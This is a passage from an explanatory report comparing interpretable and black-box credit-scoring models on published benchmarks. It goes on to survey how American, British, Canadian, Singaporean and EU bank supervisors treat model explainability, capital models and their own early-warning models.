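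One possible cause is class weighting, a setting that makes a model treat defaults as more common than they are. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* used this setting and shows that a lender can easily undo its effect. In one of its tests, logistic regression had a worse Brier score (0.158) than a more complex model (0.085). Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts the probabilities without changing the ranking, brought the regression to 0.088, so nearly all of the complex model's apparent advantage in calibration came from a step that a lender can also apply to the regression.

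Small test sets can produce large gaps between models by chance. A common test split of the German Credit data has 300 borrowers, about 90 of whom defaulted. An AUC of 0.75 on a sample this small has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.81. The interval for the difference between two models is narrower if both are tested on the same borrowers, because the same cases tend to be hard for both, but researchers still need to report it.

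Percentages can also make a modest gain look large. A rise in AUC from 0.70 to 0.74 is four points, or 5.7%. Many lenders instead use the Gini coefficient (2 × AUC − 1), on which the same rise is from 0.40 to 0.48, or 20%. Alonso and Carbó wrote in a Bank of Spain paper that advanced models might improve classification power by up to 20%, according to Central Banking's *Paper offers method for evaluating machine learning models*. A reader needs to know the measure and the baseline to compare that figure with any other.

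### Two early reference points

Researchers have measured new credit models against a benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues since it was published in 2015. It covered 41 methods on eight retail credit datasets. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) reports that the most accurate were ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* puts their advantage at three to five AUC points. The benchmark appeared four years before the EBM, so it is weak evidence about the best glass-box models available now.

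The standard example of a glass-box model giving up little accuracy comes from the 2018 FICO Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Teams had to predict whether homeowners would repay a credit line secured on their house, and to explain the predictions. A Duke University team that included Cynthia Rudin submitted a small additive model and found it about as accurate as the black-box models it had tried. The result comes from one data set of roughly 10,000 applicants, so it doesn't show how often a glass-box model can match a black box.

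### How much of the gap an additive model closes

Recent results are easiest to compare by the glass-box model they include:

| Data | Logistic regression | EBM | Boosted trees | Other complex model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending Club loans | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 | – |
| Taiwanese cardholders | 0.719 | – | 0.775 | 0.776 (hybrid) |
| East African survey | 0.854 | – | 0.873 | 0.869 (hybrid) |
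| Southern European digital lender | 0.734 | – | – | 0.792 (neural network) |
| Six data sets, adjusted to a 15% default rate | 0.716 | – | 0.770 | 0.783 (TabPFN-3) |

The first row comes from Schwartz and colleagues and is the only one with a glass-box model stronger than logistic regression. Boosted trees beat the regression by 0.3 points and the EBM beat it by 0.9, so replacing the regression with an additive model closed the gap. Pair terms barely improved the EBM, so they explain little of this result. Testing on later loans is a strength, but the researchers did not tune the full models extensively and give no confidence intervals. Better tuning might have put the boosted trees level with the EBM or slightly ahead.

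Complex models may also gain little accuracy on the Lending Club data because one of its strongest inputs, the FICO score, already combines many facts about the borrower. A lender that builds its model from raw bureau records could see a larger difference in accuracy between complex and glass-box models.

Schwartz and colleagues cite an earlier test on credit to European companies that had a similar result. Its researchers trained 12 models mainly on data from 2019 and tested them on each of the next three years. XGBoost had the highest AUC every year, with an EBM close behind, even though the EBM had no pair terms. Logistic regression did poorly. The AUC rankings also predicted profit poorly. In simulated lending, a neural network with one of the lower AUCs earned the most.

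The two hybrid results come from *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring*. The hybrid starts with a logistic regression scorecard, trains boosted trees on the scorecard's errors and adds a share of their correction to the scorecard's prediction. On the Taiwanese data, it beat the scorecard by 5.7 points, with a confidence interval of 4.8 to 6.6, and matched boosted trees. The hybrid is not a glass box because the correction is opaque. The scorecard already used weight of evidence, so it could represent curved effects to some extent. The gap between the scorecard and the hybrid could come from combinations of inputs, coarse bands or a poor fit, and an EBM trained on the same data would help distinguish these causes.

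The East African result needs more caution because the models predicted whether people in four countries had a bank account, which the researchers used as a stand-in for a digital lender's choice of whom to consider for a loan. The 1.9-point gap between boosted trees and logistic regression on that question is weak evidence about predicting defaults.

Alcarva's gap of 5.8 points is among the largest, and with 20,000 applications it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the only glass-box model in the comparison was a logistic regression, so the result does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing an EBM. The loss could be close to zero, as on the Lending Club data, or most of the 5.8 points could depend on patterns an additive model misses.

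TabPFN-3, the tabular foundation model in the last row, had the highest average AUC across Baesens and colleagues' 14 data sets, at 0.764. Three other tabular foundation models came next, at 0.760, 0.757 and 0.753, followed by CatBoost, a version of boosted trees, at 0.750. TabPFN-3 came first in 25 of the 70 tests (five for each data set), and CatBoost in four. Baesens and colleagues tuned CatBoost but ran TabPFN-3 with its default settings, so unequal tuning does not explain its lead over CatBoost.

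In data sets with more than 99 inputs, Baesens and colleagues replaced the inputs with at most 99 weighted mixtures of them, which may also have made the boosted trees less accurate. Trees work well with clear thresholds in single inputs, such as two missed payments, and mixing can blur these thresholds.

TabPFN-3's probabilities were less accurate than its rankings. It underestimated the default rate on all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, so a lender with 10,000 loans would see about 142 more defaults than it expected. CatBoost's estimates were 1.27 points too high on average, and logistic regression's were only 0.08 points too low. Lenders can usually correct such a bias by recalibrating, but a lender that applied a 10% cut-off to TabPFN-3's raw probabilities would approve some people it meant to refuse.

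### The price of monotonic constraints

Koklev measured what monotonic constraints cost by training boosted trees with and without them. Both versions had the same data and the same grid of up to 625 settings, and the study used three software packages. The costs below are relative changes, averaged over the packages:

| Data set | Borrowers in test | Constrained inputs | Loss in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
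| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending Club | 225,277 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 300 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwanese cardholders | 9,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish companies | 3,151 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

A 1.1% loss lowers an AUC of 0.775 by less than 0.01. On the German data, the confidence intervals for the loss include zero for all three packages, and one package did slightly better with the constraints. With a small dataset, a constraint can help by stopping the model from fitting chance dips.

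The Polish result is the exception, and the loss is larger than the AUC suggests. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how well a model identifies them, fell by 14% to 16%. Koklev constrained almost two-thirds of the inputs, most of them financial ratios. Some of these probably don't consistently raise or lower risk. Unusually high profitability, for instance, could come from selling off assets. A lender can reduce the loss by constraining only inputs whose direction of effect is beyond reasonable doubt.

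*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with XGBoost on Lending Club data. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, put the loss of accuracy in the second decimal place. That is a larger loss than Koklev found on Lending Club loans, perhaps because Koklev constrained only three inputs.

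These studies test only the effect of monotonic constraints, and boosted trees with those constraints are still black boxes. But the results suggest that a lender that already accepts an additive model would usually lose little more accuracy by making its curves monotonic. In the test on European companies, forcing ten of the 35 curves to be monotonic had almost no effect on the AUC.

### Where complex models gain most

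All these comparisons use tables in which someone has already turned a borrower's history into named inputs, such as the number of missed payments. Raw data, such as a year of bank transactions, has no such inputs. It might have 600 rows of dates, amounts and shop names, and the order of the rows can matter. Neural networks can find patterns in such data that nobody thought to turn into an input.

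Baesens and colleagues give the recent example of PRAGMA, a foundation model that learns from raw banking histories. Its developers report strong improvements on internal tests that included credit scoring and fraud detection. Baesens and colleagues also cite studies that improved predictions by using text or the connections between borrowers. They think deep learning has shown its value in credit mainly on data of this kind, while boosted trees remained the usual choice for accuracy on ordinary tables until the recent foundation models.

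Detecting fraud can depend on the order and timing of purchases. A thief may test a stolen card with a €1 purchase and spend €900 four minutes later, though neither purchase would be suspicious on its own. An additive model that scores each purchase separately would miss this pattern. Someone could add an input for "large purchase soon after a very small one", but they would have to keep creating new inputs as thieves change their methods.

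Comparisons on raw data often change both the data and the model. If a neural network that uses transactions beats a scorecard that uses only a credit bureau file, most of the improvement may come from the transactions. A fairer test would give an EBM summaries of the same transactions, such as the number of months in which the account ran out of money. If a neural network instead compressed the transactions into 50 numbers for the EBM, the EBM's inputs would be opaque.

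Portfolios with few loans or few defaults are another case. Baesens and colleagues tested this by shrinking nine data sets and by removing defaulters from six, this time without tuning any of the models:

| Setting | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 750 borrowers | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% default rate | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% default rate | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

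With 750 borrowers, boosted trees had almost no advantage over logistic regression, so a lender with a new product would gain little from that kind of black box. TabPFN-3 did better, probably because its earlier training on other tables partly made up for the small sample. CatBoost fell behind logistic regression at the lowest default rate, but that could easily be luck, since the Taiwanese data, for example, would have kept only about 59 defaulters, or 12 in each test portion. TabPFN-3's lead of about three points is more reliable, because it stayed ahead at every default rate tested.

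### The Rashomon argument

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which several people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The "Rashomon set" contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. Rudin and others argue that a large set may well include a simple model, and that lenders should look for one before using a black box.

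Credit data seems to suit the argument that a readable model can match a black box. In Baesens and colleagues' benchmark, the five best models had average AUCs within 1.4 points of each other, although they work in different ways. Repayment also depends on events that no application reveals, such as a later illness, which limits how accurate any model can be. Koklev cites 2019 and 2022 reviews by Rudin and colleagues that describe several cases in which a readable model matched or beat black boxes.

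But the existence of many good models doesn't guarantee that one of them is simple. Suppose four equally large groups of borrowers have these default rates:

| | Low card use | High card use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No missed payments | 5% | 25% |
| Missed payments | 25% | 5% |

Boosted trees, random forests and neural networks could learn this pattern and reach an AUC of 0.70, the maximum possible here. An additive model without pair terms can't do better than 0.50, because no input predicts default by itself. The average default rate is 15% whether card use is high or low, and whether or not there are missed payments. Adding one pair term would raise the additive model's AUC to 0.70, but one pair term would not generally be enough for a pattern that depends on three inputs at once.

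Real credit data is unlikely to look like this table, and the Lending Club results suggest that combinations sometimes matter very little. How much they matter depends on the data, so a lender has to measure it by training the best glass-box model it can and comparing it with a black box on the same later borrowers. A lender can't rely on Li's simulated credit scores instead, because they came from a linear formula, so a simple and accurate model was bound to exist.

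If the glass-box model does worse, a good simple model may still exist, because the lender may have missed a useful input or a better set of bands. Searching for one takes little time compared with how long a credit model stays in use, but the search has to stop at some point. The measured gap then shows how much accuracy the lender would give up, given the models it has.

Two models with about the same average error can also become unequal when the mix of borrowers changes. Li proves a similar result for explanations, and the same algebra works for any two models. Suppose the models' average errors differ by at most 0.001, but the simpler one's error is 0.05 higher for self-employed people. If the lender expands so that its new portfolio is 80% the old mix of borrowers and 20% additional self-employed people, the simpler model's average error will be higher than the complex model's by at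 least 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.009. The complex model could just as well be the one with higher error in some group, so the lender should compare the two within each large group of borrowers as well as overall.

### Which borrowers gain or lose

Switching models changes who gets a loan even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 50 of the same 1,000 good borrowers, but only 30 people are refused by both. Replacing one model with the other helps 20 people and harms 20 others. A switch most affects people close to the cut-off. The invented applicant would be refused by all three models, because the scorecard, the boosted trees and the additive model give default probabilities of 20%, 24% and 26.9%, all well above the 10% cut-off.

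Alonso-Robisco and colleagues found that adding monotonic constraints to XGBoost moved its estimates towards the average, lowering high ones and raising low ones. The estimates fell more for people who went on to default than for those who repaid, which helps explain the lower accuracy. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso add that the borrowers whose low estimates rose were often younger and had higher incomes.

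Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints should not, in principle, harm people's access to credit, but that depends on the lender's cut-off. Suppose the average default rate is 20% and the constraints move every estimate a quarter of the way towards it. Someone at 8% moves to 11%, and someone at 28% moves to 26%. A lender with a 10% cut-off would now refuse the first person, and a lender with a 27% cut-off would now approve the second. In this simple case, either lender could restore its old decisions by moving its cut-off, because the order of the borrowers hasn't changed. On real data the order changes too, so some people would gain or lose access to credit wherever the lender set its cut-off.

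More accurate models can also widen differences between groups. Alcarva compared approval rates for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group with those for other applicants. The group's approval rate was 0.67 times that of other applicants under logistic regression, although that model used no sensitive characteristics, and 0.58 times under the neural network. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants in both cases, it would approve about 40% of the group with the regression and 35% with the network. Baesens and colleagues cite other research that found machine-learning models especially prone to such bias.

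A lender does not necessarily have to choose between accuracy and more equal approval rates. Alcarva also trained models with methods that reduce the difference between groups. One of these, adversarial debiasing, penalises a model when a second model can predict an applicant's group from its output. It raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, both better than the ordinary logistic regression. Another method, which gives some past borrowers more weight in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 but lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. A lender could also use that method with an EBM, though Alcarva did not test one.

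Some borrowers may get worse explanations even when they get the same decision. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* calculated how much of each prediction came from the readable scorecard and how much from the opaque correction. If the scorecard gives 20% and the correction adds or subtracts 5 points, the scorecard's share is 20/25, or 80%. The study classed a prediction as opaque when this share was below 70%. By that measure, predictions were opaque for 65% of the Taiwanese cardholders and 59% of the people in the East African survey. In the survey, the rate of opaque predictions was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points higher for people with at most a primary education than for those with more. The rate was almost the same for men and women.

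Part of this difference may come from the formula. If the scorecard gives only 4% and the correction is 2 points, the scorecard's share is 4/6, or 67%, and the prediction counts as opaque even though the correction is smaller than in the first example. The survey model predicted who had a bank account, and rural and less educated people probably had lower predictions. The researchers acknowledge that their measure favours high predictions and suggest using log odds instead. A lender checking its own hybrid should also use log odds before concluding that its predictions are more opaque for one group than for another.

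## What bank supervisors accept, and the models they use themselves

Bank supervisors in the United States, Britain, Canada, Singapore and the EU all allow black-box credit models. They expect a bank to understand each model well enough for its purpose, so a model used to refuse mortgages needs more explanation than one used to sort marketing emails. The main American guidance is the loosest, since a bank can depart from it without being criticized for that alone. The strictest rules cover models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements.

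### Four demands on a model

Supervisors worry about model risk, the chance that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries, and all the guidelines cover how banks design, document, validate and monitor their models. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability, but a bank has trouble meeting any of these requirements with a model that nobody understands.

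Sound design means the model's structure and assumptions make sense. On the invented scorecard, a validator can see that heavy card use subtracts 7 points and ask whether that is reasonable. The 500 boosted trees contain no single number for the effect of card use. The validator can plot how predicted risk changes with card use, but the plot covers only the cases the validator thought to try.

Documentation has to set out the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. A bank could print every split in every tree without describing the model's logic. The limitations of a flexible model are also harder to document, because it can behave oddly for a small group of borrowers that nobody has examined.

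Validation requires people who did not build the model to challenge it. The American agencies call this "effective challenge" and expect the challengers to have expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Their 2011 guidance also expected business staff to be able to question a model's assumptions when its results seemed wrong. A loan officer can question a scorecard by pointing to a row. With boosted trees, the officer has only a list of SHAP values to question, and the list may not describe the model accurately.

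Monitoring is the supervisory demand that a black box can meet most easily. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% probability of default, the bank should expect about 50 defaults, and if the model is right, the number will usually fall between 37 and 63. Eighty defaults would reveal a problem in any kind of model. However, a bank that predicts defaults over a year has to wait a year for the full result. Explanations matter most during that wait, when the bank is making many more loans.

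Retraining raises another problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a Bank of England report on complex models that update automatically as new data arrives. Some guidelines require a bank to follow a set process whenever it changes a model, but it is unclear which of these updates count as a change.

Under all these guidelines, banks should take more care with riskier models, and complexity adds to a model's risk. Banks therefore face the most pressure to explain the models that are hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic.

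### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced the guidance that had shaped model validation in the United States for 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, supersedes the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also rescinded a booklet on model risk from the OCC's handbook for examiners and the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

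The booklet was the OCC's most detailed statement on explainability. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it defined the term as how far bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's decisions and how it reaches them. It also called for assessing whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. SR 26-2 contains no equivalent.

SR 26-2 mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check a model's design. The Federal Reserve suggests that, for some models, these measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the model. Boosted trees have no economic theory behind them, so a bank could instead support them with SHAP plots and a comparison with an EBM. But the agencies do not say which measures are good enough, so a bank that relies on SHAP must decide for itself how thoroughly to test SHAP.

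The amount of checking a model needs depends on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. Materiality means how much business depends on the model and what it is used for. Boosted trees that decide every credit card application would need much closer review than the same trees in a small trial.

The guidance is not binding. A bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, though the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. A lender could follow SR 26-2 closely and still break Regulation B if its SHAP software picks the wrong reasons for its refusal letters. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex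 models.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the new definition of a model is narrower than the old one. It covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. Adding the invented applicant's 3, 4 and 7 points is simple arithmetic, but the points come from a logistic regression, so the scorecard probably counts as a model. A list of refusal rules that managers wrote from experience probably doesn't, even if it turns away just as many people.

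The agencies also excluded generative AI, such as large language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would therefore not cover a language model that assessed loan applications, even though it would cover a much simpler set of boosted trees. A tabular foundation model is harder to classify. It is built much like a language model but outputs a probability of default, so the guidance probably covers it.

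A bank's general risk controls still apply to the excluded systems, but American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

### What American examiners ask about AI

Examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations by June 2026, without waiting for new rules, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In *Bank examiners already have a good template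 for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely. He takes a more relaxed view of the lack of federal rules than American Banker's earlier article does.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title follows an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, but the OCC (2026) says it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest.

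The OCC's central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can make payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same logic, a plain scorecard that refuses mortgages could need more control than a neural network that suggests which customers to call.

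According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may weigh explainability when it rates a use of AI, along with other factors such as the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed. The OCC also recognises that an opaque system may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law, while the bank's legal duties stay the same. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, so it does not tell a bank what explanation would be good enough if an examiner asks why a language model recommended a refusal.

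### The case for requiring glass-box models, and for exceptions

The most detailed proposals on explainability come from the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that helps supervisors with training and policy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote them in September 2025, when the older American guidance was still in force. They list five weaknesses of explanation techniques. The last column applies each one to a bank's loan refusals:

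| Weakness | Description | Consequence for a supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may not match how the model actually decided | The stated reason for a refusal may be wrong |
| Instability | A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation | Two nearly identical applicants may get different reasons |
| Inability to generalise | The explanation may not hold for a wider population | One well-explained refusal is little evidence about the rest |
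| No ground truth | No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | A bank cannot certify that its explanations are, say, 95% accurate |
| Misleading interpretations | A misleading explanation can look plausible | A reviewer's common sense is not enough of a check |

Given these weaknesses, supervisors could require banks to use inherently explainable models for decisions in critical activities, or at least to use sufficiently informative explanation techniques for black boxes. The second option is much less demanding for banks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest strengthening it by requiring several techniques, because one may not be informative enough for a complex model. Each bank would also set an explainability standard for each use, and its validation reports would have to let the supervisor assess why the model made specific predictions.

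Insurance supervisors have considered similar limits. In a 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, their international association suggests that an insurer could use complex models only to challenge or fine-tune traditional ones. A lender taking this approach would keep making decisions with a scorecard and use boosted trees to look for borrowers the scorecard misjudges.

But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also argue for flexibility, because a more accurate model can help a bank manage its risks and serve customers better, and a ban would lose those benefits. As a first step, they repeat a European Banking Authority suggestion that banks avoid unnecessary complexity. A bank might have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones, including on very different inputs.

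Their more radical proposal is a waiver. A supervisor could allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would take account of how risky the use is. In return, the bank would need safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable, repeatable results, some of them by outsiders
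- continuous monitoring of its output
- stronger data controls and human oversight
- "circuit breakers" that automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations
- for uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it proves faulty

Whether a bank qualified for a waiver would depend heavily on which simpler model its own was compared with. In Schwartz and colleagues' test on Lending Club loans, boosted trees narrowly beat logistic regression but not an EBM. Supervisors should require a bank to beat the best glass-box model it can build, because accepting logistic regression as the comparison would make a waiver too easy to justify.

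It would also be hard to show that the shortfall in explainability is limited because, according to the paper itself, there is no accepted way to measure it. A supervisor would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often the top reasons change when the bank repeats the calculation.

Waivers make most sense where complex models improve accuracy the most and mistakes are easy to reverse. Fraud detection is a good candidate, because the order and timing of purchases matter and a bank can release a wrongly blocked payment after a phone call. A waiver for ordinary loan refusals is harder to justify, because a complex model is often only slightly more accurate than a good additive one and the applicant has a right to reasons.

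### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the EU

Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published its final rules on model risk on 11 September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its AI guidelines on 7 October 2026, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has had general principles for models since 2023. The EU's most specific demands concern capital models.

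| | Who it covers | When it applies | Approach to explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Since April 2026, not enforceable | Interpretability measures are one way to check a model |
| Britain, PRA principles | Banks with approval to use their own capital models | Since May 2024 | Poor explainability makes a model count as more complex |
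| Canada, Guideline E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | From May 2027 | Requirements depend on the model's use and impact |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines | All financial institutions and all AI | In stages, from October 2027 | The draft scaled explainability controls to the risk |
| EU, ECB guide | Banks that use their own capital models | Now | Explanations of the whole model and of single predictions |

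Britain's PRA defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, so a bank could not meet the definition with a page of Shapley formulas.

Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, a bank proposing an AI model should consider how much transparency and explainability the use requires, and whether a "black box" approach needs alternative controls. The bank then rates the model's inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, and uses the rating to decide how often to review the model and who has to approve it. OSFI does not expect banks to base this oversight on the risk that remains after controls. On that approach, a bank could not move its boosted trees into a lower risk tier just by having a loan officer review each refusal.

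If a model's risk is still too high, the bank may limit where it uses the model, set aside capital against losses, or choose another kind of model. OSFI added guidance on explainability throughout the final text because respondents to the draft asked for more. Financial firms sometimes want more detailed rules on this subject, since vague ones leave them guessing what an examiner will accept.

Singapore's guidelines cover generative AI, which the American agencies left out of SR 26-2. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over a model's life cycle from October 2028. In the earlier draft, the life-cycle controls included transparency, explainability and human oversight, in proportion to the risk, according to Fintech News Singapore. *MAS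 rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Benicia Tan, 2026) reports that MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI.

### Models that set a bank's capital

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which absorbs losses so that depositors do not have to. Riskier loans require more capital. Many large banks are allowed to estimate the risk with their own models, and a model that underestimates the risk saves the bank money. This gives supervisors a particular reason to want to see how such a model works.

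When the Basel Committee first proposed allowing these models in 2001, it warned that a "black box" that the bank's own staff did not understand well would inspire no confidence in its estimates. Banks can still use machine learning in this area. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which has used it to calculate capital for credit risk.

The EU's rules require results to be "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors have pointed out that AI sometimes gives unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than those of traditional models. A strict reading of the rule could therefore block a good model. The ECB's request for both global and local explanations is easier to satisfy, because a bank can explain a surprising result without making it intuitive.

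A recital to the EU's AI Act says that systems for calculating banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. A bank could therefore use the same estimate of default both to refuse a loan, which is a high-risk use, and to calculate its capital, which is not. The bank still needs its supervisor's approval to use the model for calculating capital.

Basel III, the current set of international standards, limits the damage from a model that is too optimistic. Its output floor means that a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives, once the rule is fully phased in. Suppose the standard formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. At a minimum requirement of 8%:

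| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard formula | €100 billion | €8.0 billion |
| Bank's own models, no floor | €60 billion | €4.8 billion |
| Bank's own models, 72.5% floor | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |
| Bank's own models, 85% floor | €85 billion | €6.8 billion |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models, such as the invented 85% in the last row. Another option is to allow these models only for certain types of risk or loan. They want to avoid a complete ban because it would remove banks' incentive to develop models that could improve risk management.

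A high floor weakens the same incentive. If the bank in the example improved its model and the estimate fell from €60 billion to €55 billion, its required capital would stay at €6.8 billion. That is still €1.2 billion less than the standard formula requires, but the bank would get no further reduction for improving its model. A floor limits the harm an unexplained error can do, which is a reasonable aim if the supervisor accepts that some errors will go unnoticed, but it doesn't make the model easier to understand.

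### How well firms understand the AI they use

In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because they had bought models from other companies, while 34% said they understood it completely. The most common explanation methods were SHAP and feature importance, which ranks inputs by their overall influence. A 2025 industry survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that explainability was the top issue financial institutions raised when they discussed AI with supervisors.

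The British figures are self-reported, so they may overstate firms' understanding. Respondents could also mean different things by "complete understanding". One firm might mean that its staff can describe the training data, and another that its staff can explain why the model refused a particular person.

Supervisors differ on how to treat models that banks buy but cannot fully inspect. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is the strictest, and says that a bank must fully understand such a model before considering it fit for purpose. Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to rely on the best available information. The American agencies recognise that a vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the Federal Reserve still expects banks to understand the model's design, development data and performance. MAS holds firms accountable for AI that others supply (CNA, *Financial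 institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026).

A bank can reduce the problem before it signs a contract by insisting on running its own test cases through the model and on notice of every update. If the vendor refuses both, the bank has little more than a list of reasons it cannot check.

### Supervisors' own models

Supervisors also use models themselves, including early-warning models that estimate each bank's chance of distress from figures it reports regularly, such as capital, profits and bad loans. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have used regressions for this since the 1990s.

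Bank distress is rare, so even a good model raises many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 banks will get into trouble within a year. A model that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will list about 59 banks, of which only about 15% will get into trouble. Examiners need to know why each bank is on the list so they can decide which banks to visit first and whether to start with a bank's loans or its funding.

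Central-bank researchers disagree about whether black boxes do this work better. In 2019, Joel Suss and Henry Treitel of the Bank of England compared several methods on confidential data about British banks. A random forest clearly beat the others, including logistic regression, on AUC and Brier score. Suss and Treitel then used explanation techniques to find out what drove its predictions. But they defined distress by supervisors' assessments, so the model learned to predict those assessments, including any blind spots in them.

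Studies disagree about whether machine learning predicts national banking crises better than logistic regression. In a 2018 paper for Germany's Bundesbank, Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz used about 45 years of data from advanced economies and found that machine-learning models fitted past data very well but were worse at predicting later crises. Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues at the Bank of England found in 2020 that machine learning mostly did better, using data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. The longer record may have helped, since flexible models need many examples and crises are rare. They also used Shapley values to show that a flat or inverted yield curve, where long-term interest rates are no higher than short-term ones, was most worrying when interest rates were low and credit was growing fast. A simple regression would miss that combination unless someone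 added it to the model.

All three studies used logistic regression as the readable model, so they don't show whether an EBM, or a regression with a few well-chosen combinations of variables, would have matched the black boxes.

How much explanation a supervisor owes a bank depends on how it uses a model's score. If a high score only prompts an inspection, the score matters less because the bank can respond to the inspectors' findings. If the supervisor imposes a penalty or demands more capital, it needs reasons that would stand up to challenge. EU law requires the ECB to give a bank a hearing before most supervisory decisions and to state its reasons. A random forest's estimate would be a weak reason by itself, since the bank could not tell which of its reported figures to dispute.

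Since 2016, the FDIC has used a formula derived from a statistical model of bank failures to set what most smaller banks pay for deposit insurance. The formula multiplies measures such as capital, bad loans and recent growth by fixed weights and adds up the results. The FDIC publishes the weights in its regulations, so a bank can recalculate its own charge and see how much a rise in bad loans would add to it.

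Staff skills limit what supervisors can do with any of these models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand, and that supervisors will need training to judge the explanations banks submit. Supervisors may also use AI for some of this work. The OCC says it used AI to help prepare its November framework, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

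## Choosing a model for a lending product

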